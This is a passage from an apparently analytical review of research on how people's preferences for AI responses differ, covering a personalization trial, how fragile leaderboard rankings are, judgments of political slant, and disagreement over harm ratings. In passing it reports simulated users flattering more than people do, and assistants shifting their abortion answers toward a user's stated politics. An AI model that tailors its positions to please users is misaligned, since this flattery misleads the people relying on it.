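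Simulated users had other faults that could distort a study of how people differ. Their conversation topics were more alike than those of real participants, and they avoided sensitive subjects such as abortion. They were also more flattering, scoring 3.41 out of 10 for flattery compared with 1.18 for people. When GPT-4o ranked models after holding its own conversations with them, it put the first-listed model top 44.9% of the time and the last-listed model top 7.2% of the time. Real participants did so 24.1% and 28.6% of the time. Shuffling the models prevents this bias from favoring any one of them, but the bias still makes a simulated user's individual choices less informative.

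### Why the measured gain was so small

The trial measured what one method learned from one dataset, and several features of both would have kept the gain small even if people's tastes in AI responses varied widely. The small gain therefore doesn't establish that tastes hardly differ, although that reading would fit the offline null results of Eldagla and colleagues.

PRISM provided only about 49 scores per person, many of them for pairs of similar responses, and training went through this data once. A person with a strong but narrow preference, such as wanting poems to rhyme, might never have had a chance to show it.

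The 50-word target, like the one in PRISM, also hid differences in taste for length and formatting. An 8-billion-parameter model may be unable to vary its answers in the ways people care about. The participants may have been more alike than AI users in general. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that the original sample was disproportionately White, educated and Western.

Some of the preferences the personalized models learned may also have been out of date. Participants had rated responses from 2023 models, and many had little experience with AI at the time. Someone who once liked enthusiastic greetings may have tired of them after two years of daily use.

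Another possible reason, the researchers suggest, is that the pooled model already adapts to people through their prompts. If people who ask about religion tend to prefer balanced answers and people who ask about recipes prefer direct ones, a pooled model can learn both patterns without knowing who is asking. Returning participants who raised the same subjects as before would then get much of the benefit of personalization from the pooled model.

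Some people may also have gained much more than the average. If personalization improved ratings by 15 points for a tenth of participants and did nothing for the rest, the average gain would be 1.5 points. The researchers' analysis allows for differences in leniency but estimates a single average gain. With only four rounds per person, it would be hard to identify those who benefited most.

For these reasons, the 1.46 points are at best a weak lower bound on what personalization could achieve. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.1 to 2.8 points, so even its upper end is well below the 4.33 points that pooled training added. The gain may not have come from personalization at all, because the two trained models differed in structure as well as in what they knew about the user, and the personalized model might have written slightly better answers for everyone.

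### A stronger test

The most useful addition to the trial would be a personalized model with another participant's embedding. It would have the same structure and training as the participant's own version, so any consistent difference in ratings would have to come from what the model had learned about the participant. The researchers could create this version by changing the user ID they give the model. Judging by the trial's margin of error, they would need about 900 participants, with four rounds each, for an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 1.46 points.

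The training data would also need at least a few hundred comparisons per person between clearly different responses, some repeated judgments, and several raters for each response. People might accept the extra work if it improved their assistant. On a 100-point scale, participants gave learning from their ratings an average acceptability of 73, compared with 61 for using their demographics and 64 for using their full chat history.

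The final comparison should use a current model without a 50-word limit, include both everyday and contested requests, and follow people for longer than a single session. A user who enjoys flattery would probably prefer a model that has learned this about them after two minutes, but the researchers would need to know whether the user still preferred it after two months.

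## How model rankings change with who is sampled

People often choose a model from a public ranking, and the ranking depends partly on who voted. Many models are so evenly matched that one can move several places when a group of voters has slightly different preferences from everyone else, or just asks slightly different questions. Chance can also move a model that far, and few studies can distinguish between these causes.

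### How a small difference moves a model several places

Leaderboards such as Arena fit the Bradley–Terry model to all their votes, counting a tie as half a win and half a loss, and sort the models by score. They usually show the scores on the Elo scale, which comes from chess. On this scale, a lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(Elo_A − Elo_B)/400))

The last column of the table shows roughly how many direct comparisons it takes to shrink the 95% margin of error to the size of the lead.

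| Lead in Elo points | Chance that the leader wins | Votes needed |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50.7% | 18,500 |
| 15 | 52.2% | 2,100 |
| 50 | 57.1% | 190 |
| 100 | 64.0% | 50 |

Suppose neighboring models in a ranking are 5 Elo points apart, and one group rates a particular model 15 points higher than the average voter does. In that group, the model wins about two percentage points more often against an equally rated opponent, which is enough to bring it level with the model three places above. If neighboring models were 50 points apart, the same difference would not change the order.

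Arena's published ranks partly account for near-ties. A model's rank is one plus the number of models whose confidence intervals lie entirely above its own, so models with nearly equal scores share a rank. Studies of group differences often rank models by score alone, which makes small differences look large where many models have similar scores.

### How few votes can change the leader

Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, looked for small sets of votes whose removal would put a different model first. There were too many possible sets to test them all, so they estimated how much each vote contributed to the gap between two models and removed the votes that contributed most to the leader's advantage. They then fitted the Bradley–Terry model again to confirm that the order had changed. An even smaller set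 might also have reversed the order.

The table includes three offshoots of Chatbot Arena (for images, web design and search) and MT-bench, a set of 80 fixed questions. The last column uses ranks based on confidence intervals and counts any change in which models share first place.

| Data | Votes or games | Removed to change the top score | Removed to change the top group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 57,477 | 2 | 29 |
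| NBA basketball | 109,892 | 17 | – |
| Vision Arena | 29,845 | 28 | 125 |
| WebDev Arena | 10,501 | 18 | 160 |
| Search Arena | 24,469 | 61 | 25 |
| MT-bench, human raters | 3,355 | 92 | 92 |

Both Chatbot Arena votes were upsets in which GPT-4-1106-preview lost to models in 43rd and 45th place. Without those losses, it overtook another version of GPT-4. Upsets have a large effect because a vote moves the scores in proportion to how unexpected the result was. If a model has a 95% chance of winning, a loss lowers its score 19 times as much as a win raises it.

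Even so, two votes barely change a model's rating. The average model in this dataset took part in about 1,800 comparisons, so two upset losses are worth roughly one Elo point. The two versions of GPT-4 must therefore have been practically tied already. When Huang and colleagues removed 1% of the Chatbot Arena votes at random, the same model stayed first in 77 of 100 trials. In every other dataset, the top model stayed first in all 100.

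The basketball result shows that close competition is enough to make a ranking this fragile, even without any disagreement about taste, since nobody disputes who won a game. Huang and colleagues suggest that MT-bench was sturdier because experts judged carefully written questions, but it also compared only six models, which may have been further apart in quality.

Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026), in *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, also tested the effect of reversing or adding votes. On the same Chatbot Arena data, reversing three votes or adding nine changed the leader. Their method needed five deletions where Huang and colleagues had needed two, and 179 instead of 18 on WebDev Arena, so these counts only roughly indicate the true minimum. When Oyarhoseini and colleagues also required that the reordered models' confidence intervals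 not overlap, they needed about 13 times as many changes on average. Thirty random changes barely affected the ranking.

These tests are stricter than ordinary sampling error warrants, because random sampling rarely leaves out exactly the votes that would change the ranking. But leaving out a group of people may remove votes that lean in the same direction.

### PRISM's rankings by region and subject

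Kirk and colleagues ranked PRISM's 21 models, all from 2023 or earlier, using data from 1,246 participants who had held equal numbers of each type of conversation. Their method works like a long random walk between models. Each step picks another model at random and moves to it with a probability equal to that model's share of wins against the current one. A model's score is the share of time the walk spends on it.

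To test how much chance affects the rankings, the researchers drew 100 participants at random 1,000 times and calculated the models' scores for each sample. Preference was spread fairly evenly among the top ten models, so the winner depended heavily on who was drawn. A sample of 100 people provides about 270 comparisons per model. If these were independent, a model's win rate would have a standard error of three percentage points, or about 21 Elo points. The actual error is probably larger, because each participant made many comparisons.

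Rankings also changed with where participants came from and what they discussed:

- PaLM 2 ranked four places lower among US participants than overall.
- Llama 7B ranked seven places lower in Asia.
- Mistral 7B ranked seven places higher in Africa.
- Zephyr 7B did well in conversations about controversial subjects but not in those about anything at all, while Claude 2 did the opposite.

These are among the largest shifts, and with 21 models and several regions, some models would move a long way by chance. About 900 people were spread across the regions outside the UK and US, so the regional samples were probably not much larger than the noisy samples of 100. The shifts of seven places may reflect real regional differences, but they are weak evidence of them.

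Kirk and colleagues also compared PRISM with Chatbot Arena, using 14 models that appeared in both and drawing the same number of comparisons for each pair. GPT models did significantly worse in PRISM than in Arena, and open models such as Zephyr did better. The researchers suggest that PRISM's more diverse participants could explain the difference, but so could its prompts, which were about values and controversies, while many of Arena's were about coding. Payment may also have affected participants' judgments. PRISM's 50-word limit is another possible reason, since it removed any advantage from longer answers.

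### Who chooses the model and who has to use it

Kirk and colleagues then tested how well a small group can choose a model for everyone else. They drew a group of participants, found the model the group rated highest on average, and measured how much other people liked it. Choosing a model this way stands in for training a new one on each group's feedback, which the researchers did not attempt.

Some groups contained 10, 20, 50 or 100 people from the UK or US representative sample. Others contained 100 men, 100 White participants or 100 people aged 45 and over. The researchers measured the results for the whole national sample, and separately for participants who were not men, were not White or were under 45. They used the average rating of the chosen model and how often people who saw it gave it the top score.

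In the US sample, smaller groups were more likely to choose a model that people liked less. A group of 100 men also made a worse choice for the whole sample than a representative group of 100 did. When only one group chose, the people left out tended to be worse off.

Surprisingly, a hundred White participants appeared to choose better models for the whole US sample than a hundred representative participants did, although they chose worse models for participants who were not White. An example shows how this can happen. Suppose that, on average, a majority of 70% rates model A three points above model B, and the other 30% rate B four points above A. Across everyone, A leads by 0.9 points. Suppose also that individual preferences vary around each group's average with a standard deviation of 25 points.

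| Who chooses | Chance of choosing A | Chance of choosing B |
|---|---|---|
| 10 people from the whole population | 54% | 46% |
| 100 people from the whole population | 64% | 36% |
| 100 people from the majority | 88% | 12% |

The majority's three-point preference is easier to distinguish from individual variation than the overall 0.9-point lead. Sampling only the majority therefore identifies the more popular model, A, more reliably, but the minority gets its favorite a third as often. A larger representative sample would also identify A more often, and would still reflect the minority's preferences if they were strong enough to change the overall result.

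The experiment shows which groups tended to choose better, but the differences can be small even when they are consistent. Kirk and colleagues found similar patterns in the UK sample and when they filled in estimated ratings for models that participants had not seen. They caution that samples balanced by age, gender and ethnicity may be unrepresentative in other ways. They also acknowledge that the experiment can't separate the effects of different preferences from those of different conversations.

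### Differences between the UK and the US

In HUMAINE's data up to June 2026, DeepSeek's models and Qwen's flagship ranked three to four places higher in the US than in the UK, averaged across demographic groups. Claude Opus and GPT chat models ranked three to four places higher in the UK. Prolific describes the models Americans favored as strong on substance and those Britons favored as strong on style.

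Country can have this effect on a ranking even if it only weakly predicts any one person's vote. Prolific points out that a small difference in preferences becomes visible when averaged over thousands of people.

Suppose a model wins 51% of its contests in the US and 49% in the UK, with equal numbers of votes from each. Country explains 0.04% of the variance in the results, and someone who used it to predict votes would be right 51% of the time. But the model's rating would differ between the two countries by about 14 Elo points, which is nearly three places in the ranking if neighboring models are 5 points apart. If country explained 1% of the variance, the gap would be about 70 Elo points, or 14 places.

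Chance could also produce shifts of this size. HUMAINE's 50,769 decisive votes come to about 2,000 per model, or 1,000 per country if the two countries contributed equally. The difference between a model's win rates in the two countries would then have a standard error of 2.2 percentage points, slightly more than the tilt in the example. Several related models moved in the same direction, which is better evidence of a real difference than any one model's shift.

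Petrova and colleagues reduced this kind of error in the earlier HUMAINE study with partial pooling, which pulls each group's estimates toward the overall estimates, more strongly when the group has few votes. This makes spurious shifts less likely but doesn't rule them out. Age differences were still large for some models. Mistral's Magistral Medium ranked second among Britons under 35 and tenth among those aged 55 and over. Gemini 2.5 Pro, by contrast, had a 95.6% probability of being the best model overall, while many lower-ranked models were statistically indistinguishable.

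They also weighted the groups to match census figures. Suppose people under 35 rate a model 20 Elo points higher than older people do, and make up half of a sample but only 30% of the population. The unweighted score would be 4 points too high, almost enough to move the model one place in a crowded ranking. Weighting corrects this kind of imbalance, but only for traits that researchers record. Arena can't do the same because its public votes don't include the voter's age or background.

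### Rankings by language, profession and time

Arena's data don't include information about the voters, so researchers have used the language of the prompt as a substitute for it. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026) reports rankings for separate language families, in which each of Arena's top five models was, on average, 5 to 14 places away from its global rank. Grok-4 fell to 52nd when only votes on prompts in Afro-Asiatic languages, which include Arabic and Hebrew, were counted.

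Random error would produce some of this. Models at the top have little room to rise, so it mostly moves them down, especially in languages with few votes. But the paper found that models' scores were much further apart in rankings by language than in rankings from random subsets of votes. If the random subsets were of similar size, sampling error can't explain the difference. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) compared votes on English, Polish, Russian and Chinese prompts for 23 models and found that some pairs of models reverse their order even between these common languages.

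Differences in rankings between languages are a poor measure of differences in taste, though, because the responses change along with the voters. A Polish speaker and an English speaker may want the same answer, but a model might write clear English and clumsy Polish. The tasks may also differ between languages, and *Who Defines "Best"?* (2026) cites several studies that found a single overall ranking hides how models' performance varies between tasks.

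The data-labeling company Scale AI runs a leaderboard called SEAL Showdown, which offers separate rankings by voters' country, education, profession, language and age. Scale says it can verify these details because the voters are contributors to Outlier, its own platform. A product manager told Bloomberg that participation is voluntary and unpaid, and that contributors get free access to advanced models in return (*Scale Unveils New AI Model Leaderboard System to Rival LMArena*, 2025). Verified professions could help show whether experts judge differently from other people. But lawyers presumably ask more legal questions, so a ranking by lawyers would also reflect which models answer legal questions well.

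A leaderboard's voters can also change over time. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) uses Arena to study rising standards because its changing public judges many of the same fixed models for months. If people's standards rose equally for every model, more of them would vote that both responses are bad, but the ranking would stay the same. The ranking would change only if standards rose more for the qualities that some models lack.

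### Separating taste, prompts and chance

Differences in topic alone can move a model several places in a ranking. Suppose a model wins 60% of contests about coding and 45% of all others, whoever is judging. It wins 51% overall in a group that asks about coding 40% of the time, but 46.5% in a group that asks about it 10% of the time. The difference is about 31 Elo points, or six places if adjacent models are 5 points apart.

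The table shows how far each comparison deals with chance and with differences in prompts.

| Comparison | Sampling error | Different prompts |
|---|---|---|
| PRISM by region (Kirk and colleagues) | Random samples of 100 show how large it can be | Equal numbers of each conversation type, but participants chose the subjects |
| PRISM's choice of a model for others (Kirk and colleagues) | Repeated random draws | Not separated from preferences |
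| HUMAINE by age, politics and ethnicity (Petrova and colleagues) | Partial pooling | Both models received the same messages, but participants chose the topics |
| HUMAINE by country (Prolific) | Averages over many votes | Participants chose the topics |
| Arena by language (*Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading*) | Comparison with random subsets | Some rankings also separate tasks, but the language still differs |

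None of these comparisons isolates differences in taste, because the groups never judged the same responses. Kirk and colleagues did compare men's and women's average scores for each model within each topic, but many of those comparisons included only a few people.

The cause matters only for some uses of the ranking. A company choosing a model for British customers should prefer the one that answers their questions best, even if Americans would judge those answers the same way. A developer who wants to adapt responses to a user's nationality needs evidence that tastes differ by nationality, since the model already receives the user's question.

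Researchers can check whether shifts in rankings could be due to chance by repeatedly shuffling people between groups and counting how often random groups produce shifts as large as the real ones. To account for groups asking different questions, they can give each topic the same weight in every group, or have each group also judge answers to the other group's questions. To have an 80% chance of detecting a two-point difference in a model's win rate between groups, they would need about 9,800 votes on that model from each group, roughly ten times as many as HUMAINE has per country.

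## Political, moral and safety prompts

People who disagree about abortion or the death penalty may still want an AI to handle these subjects the same way. In the largest study of political questions, both Republicans and Democrats preferred answers that didn't seem to take a side. They agreed less about how far particular models leaned. Similarly, people in safety studies agree about extreme cases but disagree about borderline ones.

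### How Americans judge political slant

In 2025, Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall asked 24 language models from eight companies 30 political questions, on topics including school vouchers, birthright citizenship and the death penalty. Americans compared the answers in pairs and judged which way they leaned. According to Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025), 10,007 people made 180,126 evaluations, or about 18 each.

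Harrison (2025) reports in *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* that participants thought nearly all the models' answers leaned left on 18 of the 30 questions. For example, one of Alibaba's models argued that the death penalty should be abolished because human life is always valuable. It didn't mention victims' families or deterrence, and participants judged the answer left-leaning. Republicans saw a slant in models from all eight companies and Democrats saw one in models from seven, though Republicans thought it was stronger.

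These results are averages over many people, so they don't show how often two people agree about one answer. They can also hide disagreement. Google's and DeepSeek's models were rated neutral overall, although Republicans saw a slant in both and Democrats saw one in at least one of them. Perhaps the two parties saw slants in opposite directions and these canceled out, or independents pulled the average towards neutral.

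Hall's *AI's Political Architecture* describes a later round with models released by late summer 2025. Republicans again saw more left-wing slant than Democrats did, but Democrats also saw it in three of the five major models. Participants rated xAI's Grok the most left-leaning, whereas in the first round OpenAI's models were rated the most left-leaning.

### Why both parties prefer unslanted answers

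Westwood and his colleagues also instructed models to be neutral. The new answers used words such as "complex" and "sides" more often, and one from a Google model gave strong arguments both for and against the death penalty. Participants found these answers better and less biased, and said they were more likely to use the models that wrote them. Perceived slant fell most among Republicans, but their interest in using the models rose only modestly.

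In the later round, Republicans, Democrats and independents all gave much higher quality ratings to answers they considered unslanted. This is weaker evidence that people value neutrality, because someone who likes an answer may fail to notice its slant. The experiment with the neutrality instruction largely avoids this problem, since the researchers changed the answers. But the instruction may also have made the answers more thorough, which people might have liked regardless of slant.

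Republicans still rated Republican-leaning answers higher than other people did, and Democrats did the same with Democratic-leaning ones. But judging by the averages, both parties would be more pleased with unslanted answers than with answers that lean their way.

The study tested answers written without any information about the user, but in practice assistants may adapt their political answers to the person asking. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) examined what several systems said about abortion to users who stated a political identity. Some systems often refused to answer. When they did answer, all except Gemma moved towards the user's position.

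GPT's answers to strongly conservative users were neutral on average, but individual answers were split between liberal, neutral and conservative positions, so a user may see a clear slant in a single answer. Grok almost never gave liberal answers on abortion, despite its left-leaning score in Hall's survey. The model may have changed since the survey, or its answers on abortion may differ from its answers on other subjects.

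The audit measured the systems' behavior, so it can't show whether users welcome these shifts. They might, since participants in PRISM-X gave higher ratings to more flattering conversations. An assistant that learned to agree with each user's politics could then win votes even if most people say they want neutral answers.

Measured slant also depends on how researchers ask the questions. The essay *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias* criticizes a report that made models answer political questions in 30 words or fewer. Its own tests found that ChatGPT usually presents both sides under realistic conditions. Such a strict limit leaves little room for two arguments, so it can make a model look more partisan than it is in ordinary use.

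### Whether people agree on what neutral means

People can all ask for neutrality and still want different answers. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026) points out that few studies define neutrality. It proposes balanced approval as the standard, since a score of zero on a political test isn't necessarily neutral, and neither is an answer that matches the distribution of public opinion.

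An example shows how much the definition matters. Suppose equal numbers of liberals and conservatives judge three answers to a question about the death penalty.

| Answer | Liberals who approve | Conservatives who approve | Slant that liberals see | Slant that conservatives see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives equal space to both sides | 70% | 70% | None | Slightly left |
| Declines to discuss the subject | 30% | 30% | None | None |
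| Covers both sides in depth but leads with the case for abolition | 90% | 60% | Slightly left | Clearly left |

If neutral means that nobody sees a slant, only the refusal is neutral. If it means equal approval, the refusal ties with the first answer, even though most people dislike the refusal. The third answer has the highest average approval, at 75%, but conservatives see a clear slant in it. Developers will therefore favor different kinds of answers depending on which measure they optimize for.

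*NewsBench* (2026), a test of how AI systems report the news, had experts define neutrality. They concluded that it depends on the prompt as well as the response. Their procedure classifies a prompt as, for example, factual, loaded, normative or open-ended, then applies a separate standard to each type. It also treats selective refusals, omissions and unequal demands for proof as possible signs of political lean, so declining to answer isn't automatically neutral.

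These experts were working towards a common procedure, and the public might not accept the result. PRISM participants disagreed about what makes an answer truthful. An answer that gives both sides might satisfy most of them on the death penalty, but on vaccine safety some might see it as false balance.

Hall gives an extreme example from February 2024, when a user asked Gemini whether Elon Musk's memes or Hitler had harmed society more. Gemini replied that this was for each person to decide, and Google quickly fixed the problem. Hall argues that models should present the main perspectives when a question depends on competing values, but state a conclusion when the evidence is overwhelming. People who accept this rule can still disagree about which questions the evidence has settled.

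The consensus on neutrality therefore seems most secure for questions of value, where both sides recognize that there is a dispute, and less secure for factual questions with political stakes. A direct test would have people choose between answers that are neutral in different senses, such as one that gives both sides equal space and one that weighs the evidence.

### What OpenAI learned from asking the public

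OpenAI's published Model Spec sets out how its models should behave. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) compared these rules with the preferences of about 1,000 people in 19 countries, about a third of them in the US. All participants could read English.

Each participant reviewed between 5 and 20 prompts that the researchers had chosen because the ideal response was open to debate. Every prompt came with four responses, one from GPT-4o and three written to reflect different realistic opinions about how to answer. Participants ranked the responses and explained their choices without reading the rules.

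OpenAI then had GPT-5 Thinking rank the same responses by applying the Model Spec. People agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on prompts about honesty, admitting uncertainty, fairness and objectivity. The main disagreements were over political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

The 80% measures how often people agreed with a model's reading of the rules, not how often they agreed with one another. Suppose it is the share of response pairs that a participant and the model put in the same order. If a fifth of participants disagreed with the model on every pair and the rest always agreed with it, two participants chosen at random would agree 68% of the time. If all participants instead disagreed with the model on the same fifth of the pairs, they would always agree with one another.

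Whether participants agreed with each other matters most for the subjects with the largest gaps. A different default might satisfy them if they agreed that OpenAI's limits on political content were wrong, but if they were divided, some would dislike any default. OpenAI concentrated on changes that participants broadly supported and left their disagreements with each other for later research.

OpenAI has published the participants' responses, so other researchers could measure how often people agreed on each prompt. They could also recalculate the 80% figure, but the result would be harder to interpret because GPT-5 Thinking had already learned from data on human preferences. Some of its agreement with participants may come from that training rather than from the rules.

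OpenAI adopted some of the changes that participants' answers suggested and set others aside. Its review considered whether looser rules would allow large-scale political manipulation, a risk that people don't see when they judge one response at a time. Participants also didn't have to weigh competing principles, such as freedom to write erotica against children's safety. Someone might like a response and still think a company should refuse to provide it to millions of people.

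### Safety ratings with about 100 raters per item

Most safety datasets have only a few raters per item. An early exception is DICES, which Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) introduced in *DICES Dataset*. Its main US sample contains 350 conversations in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into saying something unsafe. The researchers recruited 123 people to rate every conversation, then removed 19 whose work seemed careless, leaving 104 ratings per conversation.

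Raters answered 16 questions about harm, bias, misinformation, political content and company policy. If a rater answered "yes" to any of them, the conversation counted as unsafe for that rater. Just over 60% of the overall ratings were safe, 33% unsafe and 6% unsure.

The rule makes the overall rating sensitive to small errors. Someone who answered "yes" by mistake on 2% of questions would rate 28% of harmless conversations unsafe, if the mistakes were independent. Aroyo and colleagues acknowledge that their data don't cleanly separate sincere differences in belief from careless mistakes, badly designed questions and low-quality conversations.

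Safety experts also judged each conversation and disagreed with the crowd's majority on 34% of them. For 30% of all conversations, the expert's verdict was unsafe and the majority's was safe. But a conversation counts as safe by majority even if a large minority, such as 45 of the 104 raters, considered it unsafe.

*Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (2023) found that younger raters were more likely to call conversations unsafe. Race and ethnicity affected ratings only in combination with other factors, such as gender. South Asian women were more likely than White raters to call a conversation unsafe, and East Asian women were less likely. These groups may differ only in how lenient they are.

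### Which requests divide people in PluriHarms

DICES used existing conversations, but Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) designed the prompts in *PluriHarms* to produce disagreement. They started with 5,692 risky requests and had a language model write 11 versions of each, from harmless to clearly harmful. An algorithm then picked 150 prompts on varied subjects, mostly from the middle of the range.

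One hundred Americans rated every prompt from 0 to 100 for how much harm a helpful and accurate answer from an assistant would cause. Raters largely agreed about extreme cases. Among six additional prompts, three clearly harmful requests averaged 92, and three harmless ones, such as a request for help with a resume, averaged 7.

Ratings varied most for prompts in the middle and upper-middle of the range. One divisive prompt asked which objects academic literature most often documents in self-harm incidents. Raters had no way to know whether the request came from a researcher or from someone in danger.

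Li and colleagues don't report how many prompts truly divided people, and that share would be a poor guide to ordinary use anyway, because they deliberately took about 79% of the prompts from the levels with the most disagreement. Ratings also have more room to vary near the middle of a scale than near its ends. Some of the variation is the inconsistency that Ghafouri and colleagues found when requests were reworded.

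### What predicts a rating of harm

The content of a prompt predicted its ratings much better than the raters' traits did. Features such as harm to children, self-harm and crime raised the scores, while psychological and social harms were associated with lower ones. Together, 42 such features explained 27.3% of the variance.

Raters' traits explained 2.3% of the variation in scores. People with more experience of online abuse and those who used social media more often gave higher scores, while men, liberals and people with more education gave lower ones. Including combinations of traits raised the share to 6.9%, but this regression used 24 predictors for only 100 people. By chance, 24 unrelated predictors would explain about 24% of the differences between 100 people's average scores, so the true share may be well below 6.9%.

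These results mainly describe how strict each group is. To find out whether groups react differently to particular harms, Li and colleagues tested combinations of rater traits and prompt features. Some were statistically significant, such as the effect of raters' politics on how much weight they gave to harm to children. But a model with these combinations explained about 30% of the variance, barely more than the 29.6% explained by the separate effects of prompts and traits.

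A person's own ratings were more informative than their traits. GPT-4.1's predictions of a person's scores were off by about 20 points on average when it was given 100 of their other scores as examples, compared with about 25 points when it was given everyone's average scores for the same prompts. Part of this gain probably came from learning how leniently each person scores.

The model may also have learned how each person reacts to certain kinds of request. When it had only 10 or 20 examples of a person's scores, it did better if the example prompts were similar to the new one than if they were random. Similar prompts gave no consistent advantage when the examples were average scores. However, the experiment didn't test whether another person's scores would have worked as well.

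### Why judging harm differs from choosing a response

Raters in DICES and PluriHarms judged harm, so their scores don't directly show which response they would prefer. Two people who rate a request at 75 and 95 may both want the AI to refuse. If two others both rate it at 60, one may want a refusal and the other an answer with a warning.

People can also agree about a request but not about the response to it. *DisaBench* (2026) tested language models for harms related to disability. Its four raters agreed fairly well on how harmful the prompts were, with an alpha of 0.63. But when two raters labeled each model response as harmful or safe, their average kappa was only 0.31. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because raters scored the prompts on a scale but chose between two labels for the responses.

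The two raters disagreed on 143 of 525 responses, or 27%. A fifth rater then settled these cases, calling 57 responses harmful and 86 safe. Agreement was lowest for responses involving pity (kappa = 0.09). Raters agreed more about physical harm and stereotyping, perhaps because those are easier to recognize than a condescending tone.

### How disagreement varies by kind of prompt

The table compares the main kinds of prompt, but only roughly, because the raters and questions differ from row to row.

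| Kind of prompt | What people largely share | What divides them |
|---|---|---|
| Questions of value, such as the death penalty | A preference for unslanted answers | How far a given answer leans |
| Factual questions with political stakes, such as vaccine safety | A wish for accuracy | Whose account of the facts to trust |
| Political, sexual or graphic content near a company's limits | Unclear, because OpenAI reports agreement with its rules and not among participants | Possibly where the limits should be |
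| Clearly harmful or harmless requests | A judgment of how harmful the request is | Sometimes how the AI should word a refusal |
| Borderline requests, such as questions about self-harm methods | Some concern about serious physical risks | How harmful the request is, and probably whether the AI should answer |

The evidence is most limited on whether an AI should answer at all. Some of MultiPref's raters disagreed about refusals, and PRISM participants were split over guardrails. But someone can support guardrails in general and still object to a particular refusal. PRISM participants tended to rate both evasive answers and firm opinions lower, so declining to answer would probably not satisfy most people who want neutrality.

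Some of these divisions may not last. Ghafouri and colleagues cite Philip Converse's 1964 finding that people often changed their answers to a political question when he asked it again. Preferences about AI responses could be just as unstable. One PRISM participant scored the same AI reply 63 on one occasion and 85 on another. In that reply, the AI agreed that nobody who leads an insurrection can be a good person.
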